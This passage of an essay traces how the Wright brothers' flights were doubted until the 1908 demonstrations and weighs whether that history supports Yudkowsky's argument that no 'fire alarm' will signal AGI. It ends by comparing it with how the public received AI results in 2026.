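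The French got further. In December 1905 Arnold Fordyce, who worked for a Paris newspaper owner, came to Dayton and signed an option to buy a machine for a million francs. The War Ministry took over the option and sent a commission in March 1906 to renegotiate the terms of the trials. Kelly says one member, Commandant Bonel, had watched an earlier French machine fail and was sure that nothing heavier than air could fly. Bonel met the witnesses, saw photographs and became the most enthusiastic of the group. The deal still collapsed, as the threat of war over Morocco faded and the ministry kept asking for better performance.

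Weaver, Coquelle, Hammer, Fordyce and Bonel all went to Dayton and came away convinced without seeing the machine fly. So did Alfred Hildebrandt, a former German balloon officer who interviewed witnesses in October 1907 while the Wrights were away. Good evidence was therefore available to anyone willing to make the journey, but written reports of it sent to Paris persuaded far fewer people.

The Paris edition of the New York Herald is the oddest example. In November 1906 its owner had a reporter sent to Dayton to find out the truth. The reporter found witnesses, and the Paris edition printed parts of the resulting articles. Within a week its editors explained that Europe remained sceptical because "information regarding the invention is so small".

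The same paper published the most famous expression of doubt, an editorial that said the Wrights "are in fact either fliers or liars". It added, "It is difficult to fly. It is easy to say, 'We have flown.'" Parks (2011), in *Fliers or liars?*, and Science 2.0 both date it to 10 February 1906, six weeks after the meeting at the Aero Club. Kelly dates it exactly a year later, in the same issue as a letter from Lahm about his own visit to Dayton in November 1906. Kelly is unreliable on dates, but if the letter and the editorial did share an issue, February 1906 must be wrong, because Lahm had not yet made the trip. That makes 1907 somewhat likelier, though only checking the newspaper itself could settle it. Kelly also marks a cut before "It is difficult to fly" that the usual version doesn't show, so the familiar quotation is probably abridged.

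If the editorial dates from 1906, it is a fair summary of the view that doubters were waiting for evidence. If it dates from 1907, the editors still thought the question was open after receiving Lahm's findings and those of their own reporter.

Governments had less excuse than newspapers, because they could have signed a contract without trusting the Wrights' claims. The brothers would not fly without a contract, but the contracts they offered let the buyer refuse to pay if the machine failed its trial. The French price, for example, was due only after a flight of 50 kilometres within an hour. Signing would still have tied up a large sum for some months.

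### Recognition in 1908

The US Army finally signed on those terms in February 1908, for $25,000, before any of its officers had seen the machine fly. The press was scornful. Kelly quotes the New York Globe as objecting that the Wrights' claims "still await public confirmation", and an aeronautics magazine as saying that no known machine could meet the Army's requirements.

On 1 and 2 May 1908, newspapers reported that the Wrights, who had gone back to Kitty Hawk to practise, had flown ten miles out to sea. The brothers were still assembling the machine, but the story brought Newton and other correspondents to the coast. The reporters assumed that the brothers would stop flying if anyone watched, so they left Roanoke Island at about four each morning and hid in the woods among mosquitoes and ticks. Newton wrote that in the excitement of the first flight, trained observers forgot their cameras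 and watches. The Wrights knew the reporters were there and thought it a good joke. Orville later told Newton that he was sorry they had not come over to the camp. The reporters had kept their distance because of the brothers' reputation for secrecy, even though the brothers were no longer keeping them away.

These reports convinced some people. *Scientific American* declared on 23 May that there could be "no further doubt" of the brothers' ability to fly, as Renstrom records. Others remained doubtful. A Paris journalist wrote that the Daily Mail correspondent's description did honour to his imagination. On 18 June, *Ambitious Minds Would Control Only Element That Has Defied Man* (1908), an American newspaper article, claimed in its headline only that the Wrights' aeroplane "May at Least Point the Way to Success".

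Wilbur made the first public demonstration on 8 August, at a racecourse near Le Mans. The crowd was large, mostly local, but with many members of the Aéro-Club and reporters from Paris. He flew for one minute and 45 seconds. (He still kept photographers from taking close-ups, having promised the picture rights to The Century.)

By then French pilots had been flying for months, so a flight of under two minutes was not remarkable for its length. The Wright machine stood out for how it turned. Van Hare explains that French pilots skidded round with their wings level because they feared that tilting the machine would make it crash, while the Wright machine banked steeply and went where its pilot wanted. Van Hare names the pilot as Orville, who was in Ohio at the time, but the contrast fits what the brothers had spent 1904 and 1905 learning to do. The experts in the crowd could see at once that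 nobody in France could match those turns.

Opinion in France reversed quickly. According to a note to one of Chanute's letters, Ernest Archdeacon, who had presided over the 1905 meeting, greeted a French flight in November 1907 by remarking that the Wrights "may claim all they wish". Less than a year later Léon Delagrange, one of the best French pilots, said "Nous sommes battus" (we are beaten). Van Hare connects the remark with Wilbur's flight of 21 September, which lasted more than an hour and a half. Delagrange's French record, set that month, was just under thirty minutes.

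Orville began flying for the Army at Fort Myer, near Washington, on 3 September, and the American public could finally watch him. On 17 September a propeller blade broke and the plane crashed, badly injuring Orville and killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The Army postponed the rest of its trials for a year.

### How historians explain the disbelief

Historians and curators confirm the disbelief most firmly for Europe. Parks, curator emeritus of Seattle's Museum of Flight, says that the European aviation community had turned against the Wrights and that the French press openly called them "bluffeurs". Most attribute the disbelief to the brothers' own conduct. According to East Carolina University's account, they "deliberately shied away" from reporters and photographers in 1904 and 1905 for fear of revealing how they controlled the machine. The National Air and Space Museum,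 quoted by Science 2.0, adds that while they negotiated they let nobody see a flight, or even the aeroplane, without a signed contract. It also says that they made no effort to publicise the flights at Huffman Prairie, but this overlooks the reporters they invited in May 1904.

According to the National Park Service history, the Wrights' achievements went "basically" unacknowledged from 1903 until the demonstrations of 1908, which answered the sceptics and brought the Wrights recognition. Most Americans had heard too little about the flights to reject them, so unacknowledged is a better word than disbelieved.

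## What the precedent is used to show about AI, and whether it does

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay discusses the Wrights in only a few sentences, as a historical example alongside the physicist Enrico Fermi and nuclear energy. Its main evidence is a psychology experiment. The essay does not mention the "fliers or liars" editorial or the doubts in *Scientific American*, though these parts of the story would seem to suit it best.

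### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in more than 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, according to a passage from the original paper that a reader quotes in the discussion of Katja Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms*. When a student's two companions were actors pretending not to care, 10% of students reported the smoke.

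Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance, with each student trying to look calm in front of the others. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different account, in which other people's calm makes the smoke seem harmless. Grace (2021) quotes their report that students who stayed put had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley's account, in which people sincerely miss the truth, seems to fit the Dayton editors better. Yudkowsky's, in which people suspect the truth and hide it, partly fits the Paris meeting of December 1905, where the four people who believed Weaver's letter hardly dared to say so.

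Later research broadly supports the finding that people are slower to act when others are present. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, cite a 1981 review that made 56 comparisons and found that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of them. They also describe experiments in which the effect depended on who the bystanders were. For instance, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women.

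The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video from real street conflicts, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and was most likely to when the most people were present. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument than it seems, because a bigger crowd contains more people who might help, and because anyone can recognize a fight, whereas the students had to work out what the smoke was.

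### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who would stay seated when they see smoke will leave when they hear the alarm. Yudkowsky concludes that an alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A fire alarm for AGI would be an event that made it common knowledge that AGI was close and made it socially acceptable to act on that knowledge.

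Yudkowsky expects no such event until someone has built AGI. One reason is that milestones seem less impressive once a machine has passed them. Some people used to think that a computer would need something like general intelligence to win the world chess championship. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general, but anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy too.

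He also thinks most experts are badly placed to judge when a technology will arrive, because that depends on the group with the most advanced knowledge, while everyone else goes by what they could build themselves with this year's tools. At one conference, after a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He inferred that the confident predictions that AGI was decades away were not based on a real model of progress. If he is right, people who wait for a clear sign before working on AI safety will start too late to do much good.

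### What he takes from the Wrights

Yudkowsky cites Wilbur's 1901 remark that powered flight was fifty years away to show that even people about to make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces the remark to Wilbur's speech accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908. He was telling a self-deprecating story seven years after the fact, and added that he had "refrained from all prediction" ever since. The speech is decent evidence that he was once pessimistic about flight, but weaker evidence that he had made a considered forecast.

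The other use of the precedent is a single sentence in which Yudkowsky writes that "esteemed intellectuals" were still calling heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wright Flyer, because knowledge spread more slowly then. He doesn't name any of them or give a source.

Simon Newcomb, the obvious candidate for a disbeliever four years after the Flyer, fits badly. Four years after the Flyer means the end of 1907 or, loosely, 1908, and Newcomb wrote about flight in the September 1908 issue of The Nineteenth Century, a British review. According to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908), a summary in a New Zealand newspaper, he accepted that events had already shown flight to be practicable, but argued that it would be of little use. He said that an aeroplane could not stop in the air for repairs, and that an airship would have to be at least half a mile long to compete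 with ocean steamers.

Newcomb therefore no longer doubted that people could fly, but he doubted that flight mattered. The flights of that summer may have changed his mind, so the article is a poor guide to what he thought at the end of 1907. The closest match to Yudkowsky's sentence is the categorical passage in Newcomb's 1906 book, published less than four years after the Flyer.

The inventor Nikola Tesla is another possibility. The New York Times printed his letter, *Tesla on Aeroplanes* (Tesla 1908), on 15 September 1908, twelve days after Orville Wright began flying at Fort Myer. The headline attributed to him the view that the successful heavier-than-air flier "Will Be Different". That sounds like doubt about the design, not about flight itself.

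Some eminent person probably did say what Yudkowsky reports, though he names no one. His explanation, that news spread slowly, is a bigger problem. The Paris public could read the brothers' figures eight weeks after the 24-mile flight, and the Aéro-Club members who rejected them had heard the news but had no evidence they trusted. If slow news caused the lag, we can learn little from the case about a world with the internet. But if people doubted the flights because the inventors kept their machine out of sight, faster news would not have helped much.

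### Forecasting and recognition

People can draw two claims about AI from this history. The forecasting claim is that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. The recognition claim is that people can fail to accept a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Wilbur's 1901 remark bears only on the forecasting claim, because the brothers had not yet made a powered flight.

Writers on AI mostly use the Wrights to support the forecasting claim. They most often quote the New York Times, which suggested in October 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed, that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. investingLive's *In the age of AI here's an old reminder that technology can* (2024) quotes this and points out that the Wrights flew 69 days later. Ruben's *Why AI will fail* lists the same quotation alongside bad predictions about radio, tanks and rockets.

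The recognition claim is much rarer. Even in 2025 and 2026, hardly anyone seems to have used the Wrights in print to argue that the world could overlook a working AI capability. Yudkowsky's sentence about the intellectuals comes close, but his conclusion does not depend on it. He says that nothing short of "an actual running AGI" will serve as an alarm, which leaves open the possibility that a running AGI would.

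If the parallel holds, the Wright case is more worrying than that. Nearly three years passed between the 24-mile flight and Le Mans, and a working machine existed the whole time. Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he gives a significant probability to a secret project that outsiders hardly notice until the equivalent of Hiroshima.

### Objections to the analogy

People tell the Wrights' story knowing that they succeeded, but other inventors failed. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up, and Clément Ader's, built with French government money, also failed. An editor who believed every inventor would have been wrong far more often than one who believed none. AI has a similar record of failed predictions. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* recalls that Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially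 solved "within a generation". Herbert Simon, another leading computer scientist, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. But Minsky and Simon were predicting future machines, whereas the Wrights said they already had one, so the AI examples give more reason to doubt forecasts than to doubt reports of existing machines.

Doubt is therefore a sensible first response to a stranger's extraordinary claim, and the fact that people once doubted the Wrights does not show that an AI company is right today. But the objection does not excuse failing to check, since one round of letters was enough to settle the matter for *Scientific American*.

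It is also unclear which event in AI corresponds to the first flight. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written about 2020, the roboticist Brooks compares deep learning, the method behind most current AI, to the aeroplane, and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. He expects better aeroplanes to change the world but never to reach the Moon, which takes rockets. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy that worked. The AI results of 2026 make his forecast that human-level AI will take a "long, long time" much harder to defend. Still, someone could accept every fact about the Wrights and agree with him, which suggests that the history gives little support to either argument.

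Grace objects to the idea of a fire alarm itself. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. She thinks that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people up, because the noise is unbearable, or because some authority will make trouble for anyone who stays. She argues that concern about most dangers builds gradually, without a single event that settles the matter. A few people risk embarrassment by speaking first, which makes it easier for others to join them. Her examples include the ozone hole and the early experiments with recombinant DNA, where a few worried scientists started the process. She adds that people build fire alarms, and could build one for AI by agreeing in advance which measurable results should trigger which precautions.

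A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms* thought this supported Yudkowsky's argument. The reader reasoned that if alarms hardly ever arise by themselves and nobody has paid to build one, people will tend to coordinate too late, and gave the response to COVID-19 as an example.

Grace's gradual process describes the Wrights' case well up to the summer of 1908. Belief spread from Chanute to a few officers and engineers, then to *Scientific American*, then to some readers of the Kitty Hawk dispatches. At Le Mans, by contrast, the French experts saw the same banked turns at the same moment, and each knew that the others had seen them, which is close to common knowledge. The Wrights chose when to give that demonstration.

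The stakes were also different, because an aeroplane in Ohio put nobody in Paris in danger, and an ordinary sceptic lost almost nothing by waiting. The Wright case is therefore some evidence about how people come to accept a capability, but very little about how they respond to a threat.

### 1906 and 2026

Hardly anyone who doubted the Wrights could try the machine, and a sceptic in January 1906 who wanted to check their claims had to go to Dayton or write to people there. More than a billion people now use AI, and outsiders can check some of its most impressive results. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard questions. The release, which Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), included a version for Lean, a program that checks every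 step of a proof, so a sceptic who distrusts OpenAI can run the checker.

A computer check can confirm that a proof is correct without showing how much of the work the AI did. In September, OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

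Young mathematicians have noticed the AI results. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The question was about careers, but people who thought the results were fake would have had little reason to answer that way.

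The evidence about the wider public is less direct. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates from both American parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters clearly know that AI exists and affects them, but they may not know what the best systems can do. Somebody who has only used a chatbot for recipes could hear about an AI's mathematical proof and take it for something computers have always been good at, much as Luther Beard took the Wrights' flights for something familiar.

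AI today most resembles the 1906 case where companies hold the evidence. The leading companies have stronger models than those they have released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The Wrights had also worried about what competitors might learn.

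Much like the Paris committee that received Weaver's letter, readers of that assessment have a report from an investigator who went to look and was persuaded by evidence they cannot fully see. Their investigator is better than the committee's, though, because Weaver never saw the machine fly.

Google DeepMind's statements also show why an outsider can reasonably be unsure how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

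Much of the louder disagreement about AI is over its dangers and how to regulate it, rather than whether powerful AI is possible. In September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Unlike the French press that called the Wrights bluffers, he was denying a danger rather than a capability. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). The name proves little, but a president who thought powerful AI was imaginary would have had no obvious reason to set up the task force. By November he was arguing about policy, saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*).

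Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an AI slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks was questioning Amodei's motives, which did not require doubting anything about the models.

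In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined the heads of major AI labs still writing articles against worrying when AGI was almost complete, though he warned that he had made up the details of the scenario. That detail now looks wrong. People can voice concern about AI with much less embarrassment than in 2017, and no single event caused this change, which is roughly what Grace would have expected. But Yudkowsky's main prediction has held so far. The call for a slowdown and the "hoax" remark came in the same month, so whatever the lab leaders had seen, not everyone accepted it as a sign.
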